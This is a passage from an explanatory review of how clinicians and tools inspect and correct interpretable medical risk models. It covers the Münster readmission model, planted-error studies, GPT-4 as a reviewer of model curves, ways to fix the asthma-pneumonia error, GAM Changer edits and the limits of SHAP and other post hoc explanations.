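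The doctors read values off each graph and judged three to five statements about it, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. Then they decided whether the graph belonged in the model. These are the results:

| Doctors | Values read correctly | Statements judged correctly | Agreement on which graphs to include (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with a scientific background | 89% | 82% | 0.21 |
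| Four specialists | 100% | 89% | −0.06 |
| Four residents | 84% | 78% | −0.12 |
| All twelve | 91% | 83% | 0.01 |

Someone who knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would score 83%, since guessing would get half of the statements right. The doctors' median rating of their own understanding was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels. Those with a scientific background felt the most certain, but the specialists judged more statements correctly.

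Doctors had the most trouble reading values off single-variable curves for variability. They did about as well on the statements whether a graph showed one variable or two, and whether it followed medical knowledge or contradicted it. But a doctor can correctly answer that the risk is lower at 35 breaths per minute than at 30 without noticing that this is odd.

The decision to include or exclude a graph is closer to what a safety review requires. Hegselmann and colleagues measured agreement on it with Krippendorff's alpha:

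alpha = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is how often pairs of doctors disagreed, and Dₑ is how often they would disagree by chance. Alpha is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The twelve doctors' alpha was 0.01, with a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.10. The figures for the groups of four are too uncertain to compare.

The paper doesn't report how often the doctors excluded the four graphs that contradicted medical knowledge, but their low agreement limits how well they could have done. If every doctor had excluded 70% of those graphs and 30% of the others, alpha would be about 0.16, which is above the interval. Rates of 55% and 45% would give an alpha of about 0.01. Three of the twelve doctors could have sorted the graphs perfectly while the rest guessed, but the hospital would not have known which three to trust.

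Hegselmann and colleagues expected low agreement and attribute it to the doctors' different standards. Some doctors included many graphs and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others accepted only graphs that matched their medical knowledge. The question may also have been impossible to answer well, because whether a graph is unsafe depends on the decision that the predictions will guide, which the question did not specify.

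The doctors also had less information than a real review team would. To keep the test simple, the researchers left out the error bars and the histograms showing how many patients each part of a curve represents. Even the team that chose the graphs found it hard to decide which ones contradicted medical knowledge.

The researchers themselves found real problems while preparing the test. After looking at the curves, they removed 157 implausible measurements from the data. They also noticed that a standard consciousness score and the separate scores that add up to it each had a curve, so a reader would have to interpret these curves together.

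### Four hours with a readmission model

In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022), clinicians inspected a model built from their own hospital's records. It predicts whether a patient who leaves intensive care will return or die within three days, which happened after 5.7% of 15,589 stays. The researchers derived 1,423 features, such as the lowest heart rate in the last four hours, from 169 variables. A program selected 80 of these features for an EBM and then added five pair terms.

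Two senior physicians and the model's developer read the 85 terms together. It took them four hours, or just under three minutes per term. At that pace, the 4,456-term readmission model from 2015 would take more than 200 hours. They had agreed in advance on four problems to look for:

| Problem | Terms with the problem | Removed terms with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| It reproduces a disparity in health care | 0 | 0 |
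| It comes from how the hospital produced the data | 8 | 6 |
| It contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Nobody can tell what it means | 17 | 10 |

Some terms had more than one problem. Altogether the team flagged 33 terms, removed 18 of them and kept the other 15.

The team's best find concerned a blood test that measures how long blood takes to clot. The model predicted a lower risk for patients whose longest clotting time in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. Using the histograms, the team recognised that the hospital had changed its procedure for the test in 2019. The lower risk was an artefact of the old procedure for heart-surgery patients and would not hold for future patients, so the team removed all five clotting curves.

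According to Hegselmann and colleagues, nobody had raised this problem before the inspection, so the case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal an unknown error. Finding the error also depended on local knowledge, since a doctor from another hospital would have had no reason to suspect the test.

By the counts above, the team kept seven of the 13 terms that contradicted medical knowledge. Most curves had some problem, so the team removed a term only when the problem was clear and affected many patients. This rule is a reasonable way to avoid deleting most of the model, but it protects small groups poorly. For example, it could let through a curve that underestimated the risk for a few pregnant women, which is the kind of error the Pittsburgh team feared.

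The team kept the age curve, one of the most important, although it has a peak at 60 that the paper says has no obvious explanation. Another curve shows a raised risk when red cells make up about 25–28% of the blood, but a lower risk below that range, where doctors would expect it to be higher. The paper presents this curve as an example of a removed term, but its full list of terms marks the curve as kept.

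The team also noticed two unhelpful habits in themselves. They tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence. For example, someone who saw that the model associated asthma with a lower risk of death could assume that asthmatics seek care early, and the graph would contain no evidence against that explanation. The team also found that the harder a curve was to understand, the more they trusted that the model had found something useful, which made it harder to justify removing the curve.

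The team judged all five pair terms unreadable, although they were the most important terms in the model. One combined age with the variability of the blood's acid balance. The team could see what the heat map for such a term showed but could not work out what it meant for patients. In the earlier test, the twelve doctors judged statements about heat maps roughly as accurately as statements about curves, so that test probably overestimates how well doctors can review pair terms.

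### Whether the inspection improved the model

Hegselmann and colleagues report that inspection improved the model's performance on held-out patients, and suggest that the model therefore generalises better. These are the results on the held-out patients, with the second measure explained below:

| Model | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80 curves | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| 80 curves and five pair terms | 0.646 | 0.113 |
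| 67 curves that remained after inspection | 0.680 | 0.119 |

Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall. Ranking patients at random would score about 0.06 here.

The inspected model's AUC is 0.034 higher than the 85-term model's. But adding the pair terms had lowered the AUC by 0.035, so removing them is enough to explain the gain. A developer could have rejected the pair terms by comparing scores, without any doctors. The inspected model's AUC is within 0.001 of that of the original model with 80 curves, and its area under the precision-recall curve is slightly lower. These differences are all uncertain, because the AUCs of the original and inspected models varied by about 0.025 between repeated runs on different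 periods.

Removing the clotting curves should have improved predictions for the held-out patients, because they were the most recent ones and the old clotting pattern had probably stopped applying to them. Any benefit was either too small to see or cancelled out by the other removals.

The team deleted 13 curves that they distrusted, and the AUC hardly changed. If this is typical, hospitals can remove curves they distrust without lowering the AUC much. But the AUC doesn't measure whether the removals made the model safer.

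### Data scientists and planted errors

We can't tell what share of the errors in the two Münster models the doctors found, because nobody knows how many there were. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted the errors themselves. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts from 1994 US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Six had a GAM, and five had SHAP charts for a boosted-tree model.

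Four of the planted problems affected the graphs of particular variables:

| Planted problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The average age, 38, replaces the true age of 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two variables record the same education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours are in arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

They noticed these problems 11 times out of a possible 44 (25%). They did much better on two more general questions. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight recognised that 20 wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model.

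Kaur and colleagues made the problem easier to catch than it would be in a hospital. They counted any mention of confusion or suspicion as noticing it, and they asked directly about the affected variables, whereas a hospital's reviewers would first have to find the right graph. The data scientists still rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

The false ages, an error of the same kind as the filled-in oxygen values in MIMIC-II's hospital data, caused a spike in predicted income at age 38. One data scientist who used the GAM saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The Münster physicians had noticed themselves accepting patterns in much the same way.

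Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half of them saw charts with shuffled labels, which made the least important variables appear the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable. GAM users were more sceptical than SHAP users and read the charts more accurately. But the shuffled labels did not significantly affect whether people thought the model was ready for use. Across all the groups, about two-thirds gave it a favourable rating. People with more machine-learning experience tended to be less willing to deploy it.

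Doctors might do better with a clinical model, because a protective effect of asthma would surprise a doctor more than a spike at age 38 would surprise a data scientist. But they might be worse at finding duplicated variables or badly filled-in missing values, which data scientists deal with every day. A review team probably needs both doctors and data scientists, as the Münster team had.

### When people see the model while making a decision

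Some hospitals might skip a formal inspection and instead show doctors the model's calculation for each patient, hoping that they will notice mistakes as they go. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this idea on 3,800 members of the public who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone. The simpler version of the formula was

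price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For ordinary apartments it worked fairly well. But it gave a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet a price of $1,516,000, because it valued bathrooms without considering how many bedrooms there were. The researchers measured how far people moved away from this inflated price. They ran four experiments:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the mistake |
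|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Real New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half of the people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | People corrected it less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

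People who saw the simple formula were better at anticipating the model's predictions, so they did understand it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment, and the effect of the warning supports this.

A doctor who studies the 56 contributions to a pneumonia patient's risk could likewise have less attention left for the patient. The experiments suggest two simple precautions, asking the doctor to write down an estimate before seeing the model's and having the software flag unusual patients. They don't show that either would work in a hospital, since the participants were laypeople paid between $1 and $2.50. Professionals who price apartments or treat pneumonia might notice more.

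The paper also offers some evidence for readable models. The researchers needed apartments on which the model would fail, and they found them by reading its formula, where the $350,000 per bathroom stood out. They say this would have been harder with a black box. They succeeded where the participants did not, but they had built the model, had plenty of time and were looking for a weakness. People inspecting a model before deployment can at least be given plenty of time and asked to look for weaknesses, even if they did not build it.

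### Language models as reviewers

It is impractical for people to read every term in a model with thousands of them, so a hospital might have a large language model read them first. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* describes converting each curve to text and giving GPT-4 one curve at a time. The whole pneumonia model exceeded GPT-4's input limit, but no single curve used more than about 7% of that limit.

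They first tested whether GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 could read the curves at all:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a value | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also wrongly classified nine of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling. The researchers consider most of these mistakes excusable because the curves nearly fit those descriptions. The mistakes may matter more in a safety review, since a small dip in a rising curve could be an effect of treatment.

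When the researchers asked for surprising patterns in the creatinine curve, GPT-4 found the drops in risk and suggested that there might be too few patients with such high values, or that these patients got more aggressive care. It also noted the wide error bars. A clinician rated the answer as accurate and potentially useful, but this was only one curve, and the researchers had picked it. The pneumonia records have never been public, but several papers describe them, so GPT-4 could have learned about some of their oddities in training, and the asthma pattern is so well known that it would be useless as a test.

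In two further experiments, the researchers deliberately reversed curves in the models. In a model of who survived the *Titanic*, they swapped the effects of being male and female. GPT-4 reported that men were more likely to survive and called this counterintuitive. In a model that identifies a species of iris, they turned every curve upside down. GPT-4 reported that the species has long, wide petals, although its petals are short and narrow. It recommended further validation but did not call the result wrong, even though it had seen the true iris data in training. In both cases the researchers had asked only for a description, so asking GPT-4 to look for errors might have worked better.

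All these results come from models released in 2023. Current models are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to what a hospital could expect now. But even a more capable model could not know that a hospital in Münster had changed its clotting test unless someone had told it or written it down. False alarms would also take time to check. If a language model wrongly flagged 5% of the 4,456 terms in the readmission model, checking those 223 terms would take over ten hours at the Münster team's pace, though that is still far less than the 200 hours needed to check every term. The researchers recommend that human experts verify whatever GPT-4 finds.

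### What a decisive test would look like

None of these studies had clinicians search a clinical model for a known set of errors. The Münster studies had no planted errors, no comparison group and no way to count false alarms, and they did not measure whether patients would be safer. Kaur and colleagues did plant errors, but in income data.

A better test would start by planting errors in hospital records. For example, researchers could change some recorded deaths among patients with diabetes to survivals, as if these patients had received unusually good care. Changing the records is more realistic than redrawing a finished curve, because the error can spread to related variables such as insulin. Some planted errors should reverse a curve, others should only weaken it, and a few should affect very small groups.

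The researchers would then tell clinicians what decision the model is for, but not where the errors are, and assign them at random to three groups:

- **Interpretable model.** These clinicians get all the graphs, with histograms and error bars.
- **Black box.** These clinicians get SHAP charts for a black-box model trained on the same records.
- **No model.** These clinicians get only the list of variables and a description of how the hospital treats its patients. They name the variables most likely to mislead a model.

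The last group is easy to overlook, but it matters because a doctor who knows that asthmatics go straight to intensive care might predict the asthma problem without seeing a model. If this group did as well as the others, the graphs would not have helped.

A test of how well clinicians find errors should also count the sound terms they flag by mistake. Suppose a model has 60 terms, five of them with planted errors. One reviewer flags four of the five and 20 sound terms, while another flags three of the five and two sound terms. The first finds more errors, but five out of six of her flags are wrong. The Münster team flagged 39% of their model's terms, which could mean they were thorough or too suspicious.

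Real records also contain errors that nobody planted, so some apparent false alarms would be correct. Researchers could account for this by giving other clinicians a model trained on the unaltered records. If 60% of clinicians flagged the diabetes curve in the model with the planted error and 15% flagged it in the model without it, the difference of 45 percentage points would measure how well clinicians detected that error.

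The test would need more people than the studies so far. Suppose that clinicians find 50% of the planted errors with the interpretable model and 30% with the black box. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the standard formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7)/(0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

attempts per group. If each clinician looks for five errors, 18 clinicians per group would provide 90 attempts. But a clinician who finds one error is more likely to find the next, so the attempts are not independent. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, each group would need about 33 clinicians.

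Because the researchers would still have the unaltered records, they could also count how many patients the model would wrongly send home before and after the clinicians corrected it. This would measure safety only against the planted errors.

An ordinary clinical trial would be little better at detecting such errors. If 2% of patients die, and an error doubles the risk to 4% for one patient in 100, the overall death rate would rise from 2% to 2.02%. A trial would need more than seven million patients in each group to detect that difference. If the researchers followed only the affected patients, about 1,100 in each group would be enough. But they would have to know which patients the error affected, and once they knew that, they could not ethically leave it in the model.

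## Correcting a model after an error is found

Caruana and colleagues mention five ways to correct an error like the asthma pattern: set the asthma term to zero, redraw it as positive, delete the variable, drop the asthmatic patients, or change their recorded outcomes. Other researchers have suggested forcing the curve to rise or adding a variable for treatment. Some of these corrections leave most of the error in the model through other variables.

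The hypothetical hospital can show the differences. Its asthmatics had a death rate of 8% in intensive care but would have had one of 20% at home, while the rate for other patients was 11% in either place. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 asthmatics and 300 of the 9,000 others also have a prescription for an inhaler, which has no effect of its own on the risk of death. A logistic regression with these two variables gives asthma a weight of −0.35 and the inhaler a weight of zero. These are the risks it predicts after each correction:

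| Correction | Asthma, inhaler | Asthma, no inhaler | No asthma, inhaler | No asthma, no inhaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 8.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Set the asthma term to zero | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Redraw it as +0.70 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Delete asthma and retrain | 8.8% | 11.0% | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| Drop the asthmatics and retrain | 11.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
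| Record every asthmatic as dead and retrain | about 100% | about 100% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Forbid asthma to lower the risk during training | 8.8% | 11.0% | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| **True risk at home** | **20.0%** | **20.0%** | **11.0%** | **11.0%** |

### Editing the fitted term

The simplest correction is to set the asthma term to zero. If the hospital admits everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it will now admit the asthmatics. But if its threshold is 12%, it will still send them home, because their predicted risk is only about half of their true risk if sent home.

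Zeroing a centred term also slightly lowers the predicted risk of patients without asthma. In the pneumonia model, centring would add 0.022 to these patients' scores if one patient in ten has asthma. Removing that amount would lower a predicted risk of 1.01% to 0.99%, which matters if the hospital sends home patients whose risk is below 1%. An editor can avoid this by raising the value for patients with asthma to match the value for those without it.

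Pair terms can make the edit go wrong. If the asthma graph shows a higher risk and the protective effect is in a heat map of asthma and age, deleting the graph makes the model predict even lower risk for asthmatics. The editor should therefore purify the model first, then remove asthma from the heat maps too. Caruana warns about a related trick he calls "cheating", in which someone flattens a graph by moving its effect into the pair terms. The graph then looks corrected, but every prediction stays the same.

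Changing the asthma term to a positive value could let the model predict asthmatics' true risk at home, but someone has to choose the value. The +0.70 in the table is correct only because the example is invented. A single value also treats all asthmatics alike, whether they last wheezed as children or were in intensive care last month.

### Changing the data and retraining

Deleting the asthma variable and retraining the model works much less well here than zeroing the variable's term. Of the 1,200 patients with inhalers, 105 (8.8%) died, compared with 11.0% of the rest. The retrained model therefore gives the inhaler a weight of −0.25, which restores about 70% of the asthma effect. With a threshold of 10%, the uncorrected model would lead the hospital to send home 1,000 asthmatics, causing 120 extra deaths. The retrained model would reduce these figures only to 900 asthmatics and 108 extra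 deaths.

The error is also harder to see, because the model no longer has an asthma graph and a lower risk with an inhaler looks plausible. Caruana therefore advises keeping a suspicious variable in the model during training and removing its effect afterwards. Setting a fitted term to zero doesn't change the other terms, so the inhaler's weight stays at zero.

Setting the asthma term to zero corrects the model only if that term accounted for the whole effect. An EBM tends to split an effect between closely related variables, so up to half of it might remain in the inhaler term. The editor then has to find and correct the related terms too.

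Dropping the asthmatics from the training data removes the proxy in this example, because the remaining patients with inhalers have the same risk as everyone else. In real records, many of the remaining inhaler users would have chronic lung disease, which also appears to lower the risk in the pneumonia data. Asthmatics with no recorded diagnosis would also stay in the data. Because the model would be retrained without any recorded asthmatics, its predictions for them would rest on the assumption that they are like other patients. A hospital could reasonably decide not to use the model for asthmatics.

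The crudest option is to record every asthmatic in the training data as dead. Caruana and colleagues note that this confuses care with death. In the example, it raises the recorded death rate from 10.7% to 19.9%, and no finite weight for asthma is best, because a larger weight always fits the false deaths better. The hospital would then admit every asthmatic, but a one-line rule would do the same without false records. With boosted trees, some of the false deaths might also raise the predicted risk of other patients with inhalers. A milder version would change only 120 survivors to deaths, to match the 20% risk at home, but the hospital doesn't know that risk, which it would also need to redraw the asthma term.

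Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, suggests adding a variable for whether the patient recently saw a lung specialist. He expects the retrained model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk, but he did not test this. The variable might help if asthmatics did well because of their regular care, but it would miss the effect of intensive care. Patients who see a specialist may also have worse asthma, which would make the variable's weight hard to interpret.

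A variable for intensive care would be more direct, but in the example it would be identical to the asthma variable. If a random 75% of the asthmatics had gone to intensive care and the rest had stayed at home, the model would learn +0.70 for asthma and −1.06 for intensive care. To decide on admission, the doctor would have to enter "no intensive care" for every patient. Entering the care that an asthmatic would normally get would produce the 8% again.

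### Forcing a curve to rise

A monotonicity constraint prevents a curve from falling, or from rising, as the variable increases. Developers can apply it during or after training, and for asthma, whether it works depends on when they apply it.

Applying the constraint during training stops the asthma weight from going below zero. The weight would otherwise be negative, so it stays at exactly zero while the other terms adjust. The result is the same as deleting the variable and retraining, and most of the effect shifts to the inhaler variable. An InterpretML developer describes this problem in *Monotone models*, in a reply to a user, Garve. When the developers tried constraints during boosting, the models tended to compensate through correlated variables, so the developer suggests that it may be better to adjust the finished curve. InterpretML's documentation now lists a setting for monotonicity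 constraints in EBMs.

The usual way to adjust a finished curve is isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls. If three neighbouring points with equal numbers of patients have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, it replaces the last two with their average, so the scores become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. On the centred asthma graph, the weighted average of the two points is zero, so isotonic regression sets the term to zero and can never make asthma raise the risk.

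Recent research has continued to build such constraints into training. Salvadé and Hillel (2026) present *ParamBoost*, a GAM whose smooth curves can be made to rise, fall or bend in a chosen direction. They state that existing glass-box models lack support for expert knowledge, which overlooks the EBM setting. They also report that the unconstrained version of ParamBoost outperforms the best existing GAMs.

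*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compares boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints on five public credit datasets, and defines the "price" as the relative change in standard performance measures. This definition could be misleading in medicine, because removing the asthma pattern would count as a loss of performance.

### GAM Changer

Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer so that doctors could edit a model's curves without writing code. The user loads a trained GAM and a sample of patients into a web browser, selects part of a curve and chooses a tool:

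- **Move** drags the selected scores up or down.
- **Interpolate** replaces them with a straight line.
- **Make monotone** applies isotonic regression to the selected part only.
- **Align** sets them all to the score at the left or right end, or to their average.
- **Delete** sets them to zero.

After each edit, the program recalculates accuracy and AUC for all patients in the sample, for those the edit affects, or for a group such as women. Another panel compares the affected patients with everyone in the data and ranks the variables by how much the two groups differ. For an edit to asthma, inhalers and wheezing would probably be near the top of the list, which could help the editor find the proxies.

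*Interpretability, Then What?* describes how a machine-learning researcher used the tool on the pneumonia model during a video call with a doctor and two other researchers. They first raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients. The change affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, disproportionately women. The model now wrongly predicted that two survivors among them would die, which lowered its accuracy by 0.0004. The team also replaced the jump in predicted risk at age 86 with a straight line from 81 to 87, so that patients just below the jump would not miss care.

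They then set the effect of asthma to zero. The paper calls this conservative, since asthmatics may really be at higher risk, and says further experiments are needed. It doesn't describe any edit for chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which Caruana and colleagues had flagged for the same reason. If any of the model's ten pair terms included asthma, deleting the graph for asthma alone would have left the effect of those terms in place.

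The accuracy check is weak evidence that these edits are correct, because the 5,000 patients came from the training data and a correct edit to how the model treats asthma should make predictions on old records slightly worse. The check can catch an accidental edit that ruins the model, but it can't confirm that a deliberate edit is right. The paper acknowledges that overall measures barely respond to small edits and that accuracy is secondary to safety.

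### A sepsis model that predicts what doctors do

The second case was a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, trained on 26,564 children at a large hospital. It used seven measurements, such as temperature and breathing rate, and 83 keywords from the main complaint, such as "fever" or "fall". Its AUC was 0.865. A doctor on the research team edited it after discussing each change with three colleagues.

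The temperature curve had a peak in risk at about 96°F (35.6°C). The doctor saw no reason why a child at that temperature should be in more danger than one at 95°F, and replaced the peak with a straight line. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F (39.4 to 40°C), which might have led doctors to underestimate the danger of a high fever, so the doctor flattened it. For fast breathing, the doctor made the curve monotone rather than straight, to keep a plateau at moderately fast rates. These rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who probably don't have sepsis.

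It was harder to decide how to correct the model for very low blood pressure. The model predicted lower risk for the lowest readings, but only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had readings more than 20 below normal for their age, and most of those readings were probably errors. The doctor raised the predicted risk for very low readings anyway, because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case.

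The edits follow medical knowledge about sepsis, but the model predicts whether a child received sepsis treatment, not whether the child had sepsis. *Interpretability, Then What?* nevertheless describes the temperature scores as the risk of dying from sepsis. A dip at 103°F means that doctors were less likely to treat children with that temperature for sepsis, after allowing for the other variables. The paper suggests that doctors may have waited to see whether medicine brought the fever down. If waiting was sensible, flattening the dip could lead to unnecessary treatment.

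A group can look misleadingly safe in the pneumonia data because it received effective care, and in the sepsis data because doctors tend to overlook its sepsis. A model that misses the same sepsis cases as the doctors gets a higher AUC. A doctor reading the model's curves might also overlook those cases and see nothing to correct. Editing a few curves can't fix the underlying data, which record treatment decisions rather than who had sepsis.

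The paper says the edited model would be adapted for use in a large hospital, where the researchers planned to monitor it over time, but it gives no results from patients treated with the model's help. Hegselmann and colleagues likewise tested their edited readmission model on past stays in Münster. The Pneumonia Severity Index is in everyday use, but it simply leaves asthma out, so its use doesn't show whether editing a fitted model makes patients safer.

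### Data or opinion

One objection to hand edits is that they replace patterns in the data with somebody's beliefs. GAM Changer's developers asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan model, and some raised this objection. One felt it was more "objective" to retrain a model until it learned the expected patterns. Another worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Two others found editing natural because they already revised their models with doctors or business partners.

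They also disagreed about one curve, which showed that people with almost no debt were slightly less likely to repay a loan than people with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway. One said that other variables would account for inexperience, and the other didn't want to penalize people for having no debt. A third participant kept the pattern but smoothed out small bumps, and a fourth would not change it without asking finance experts. The researchers had suggested this edit in their list of tasks, so people working without suggestions might have differed even more.

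The data scientists had volunteered through the online forum of a GAM library, and all had built GAMs at work, so they probably liked the idea of editing more than most. But the alternatives they used at work also involve opinion. Some removed variables whose curves looked wrong, and the one who preferred retraining chose among models partly by whether they had learned the expected trends. Choosing a model this way also fits it to someone's beliefs, and it leaves less of a record than changing a curve by hand.

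The objection is even weaker for asthma, because even leaving the weight at −0.22 relies on the belief that asthmatics will do as well at home as they did in hospital. It is much stronger for a bump in an age curve, where nobody knows whether the data or the editor is wrong.

GAM Changer's main safeguard is its history, which saves every edit with a time and a message explaining the reason. Users can undo any edit and must confirm all edits before saving the model. One data scientist said that auditors could use the history. The developers acknowledge that users could still introduce bias or deliberately manipulate predictions, and they call for guidelines on editing.

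Such guidelines would have to depend on the decision the model informs. Most of the edits described in the two medical cases raised the predicted risk, because the doctors feared missed cases more than false alarms. *Interpretability, Then What?* gives prostate cancer screening as a case where false alarms do more harm, so a cautious editor might lower the predicted risk instead. Some users should not edit the model at all. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary, gives the example of an insurer estimating how much money to set aside for patients who will survive.

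### How large the correction should be

A doctor may be confident that asthma should not lower the predicted risk but not know whether the right weight is 0, +0.3 or +0.7. Even choosing 0 is a guess, because it means assuming that an asthmatic at home has the same risk as a similar patient without asthma.

The best evidence would come from asthmatics whom doctors treated at home, but there may be too few of them. If 100 were treated at home and two died, the 95% interval for their log odds of death would extend about 1.4 either way, too wide to distinguish a weight of −0.22 from one of +0.70. The patients treated at home would probably also be the milder cases.

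Differences between hospitals could help researchers estimate the risk to asthmatics without intensive care. Suppose that 11% of asthmatics died in hospitals that sent 75% of them to intensive care, and 14% died in hospitals that sent 50%. If the trend continued in a straight line, 20% would die with no intensive care. This estimate assumes that the hospitals' patients were otherwise alike, and it is for patients on an ordinary ward, whose risk may be lower than it would be at home. Researchers would also need records of who got intensive care.

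Without such data, a hospital could ask several doctors to estimate the weight separately and then check whether their disagreement would change any decisions. If the hospital sends home patients whose predicted risk is below 1%, a weight of zero and a weight of +0.70 lead to different decisions only for asthmatics whose other findings give them a risk between 0.5% and 1%. The hospital could count these patients in its records. If there are only a few each year, a doctor can review each of them, so the exact weight hardly matters.

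## Other ways to catch errors before deployment

Other checks are useful for black-box models, which have no curves to edit, and may also be worth running on interpretable ones. Developers can explain a model's predictions after training, test the model on other patients, run it alongside normal care without showing clinicians its predictions, hold a randomised trial, or map out the causes of the outcome in advance. The pneumonia model would have passed several of these checks with the asthma pattern still in it.

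### What SHAP would show

SHAP splits a prediction among the variables with a formula from game theory. For a model with only two variables, asthma and age, the share that goes to asthma is

φ = ½[v(asthma) − v(nothing)] + ½[v(asthma, age) − v(age)]

Here v is the model's average log odds when the patient's values for the variables in brackets are fixed and the rest come from random training patients. The first half measures what asthma adds on its own, and the second half measures what it adds once age is known. With more variables, SHAP averages over every order in which they can be added.

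Suppose a boosted-tree model has learned that asthma lowers the log odds of death by 0.1 in patients under 65 and by 0.5 in older patients. One patient in ten has asthma, half of the patients are 65 or over, and being 65 or over adds 0.6 for patients without asthma. The SHAP value for asthma is then ½(0 − 0.27) + ½(0.10 − 0.55) = −0.36 for an older patient with asthma and −0.18 for a younger one. But removing asthma from their records would raise their log odds by 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. The SHAP values don't match these changes because SHAP attributes part of the interaction to age and compares each patient with the average patient rather than with one who has no asthma.

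The sign is still right in both cases. If a team plotted the SHAP values for asthma across all patients, they would see the asthmatics below zero, and a doctor would probably find that as surprising as the graph in a GAM. The usual summary chart is less helpful because it ranks variables by the average size of their SHAP values and does not show whether each variable raises or lowers the risk. If asthma lowers the log odds by 0.22 for one patient in ten, its average size is only 0.04, which would put it far down the chart.

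Editing a SHAP chart does not change the model. The team could add a fixed amount to every asthmatic's log odds after the model runs, but in this example no single amount would be right for both age groups. Adding 0.3 would leave the older asthmatics' log odds 0.2 too low and make the younger asthmatics' 0.2 too high.

Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, stress that SHAP values are not evidence of causal effects. They recommend repeating the analysis on 1,000 resamples of the patients and rejecting a model if its most influential variables keep changing rank or direction. The asthma pattern would pass this test, just as it persists across the resampling behind an EBM's error bars. They also recommend checking whether the influential variables make clinical sense. This check could miss the asthma error too, because asthma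 might not be influential enough for anyone to check, and it makes clinical sense as a predictor of death from a lung infection, even though the model has the direction wrong.

### Explanations when nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted errors in image models to see whether explanations would reveal them. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every image of a child before puberty, so that a network could estimate bone age from the tag. The other signals were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on a signal, they added the signal to other images and counted how often the prediction switched to the matching class. They called a network flawed if this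 happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

They tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Feature attribution** highlights the pixels that influenced a prediction.
- **Concept activation** measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as "hospital tag".
- **Training-point ranking** lists the training images that influenced a prediction most.

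To test feature attribution, Adebayo and colleagues scored how similar two maps looked, treating scores above 0.75 as high and scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. On tagged hand X-rays, they compared each network's maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The flawed network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 and the sound network's scored 0.46 to 0.61, so the maps partly highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

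A reviewer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. On those images, the similarity between the flawed and sound networks' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four attribution methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the flaw. Most of these scores count as weak similarity on their own scale, so the flawed network's maps did look different. But a reviewer would normally have only one network and nothing to compare its maps with.

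Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and left the other group uninformed. These are the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
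|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
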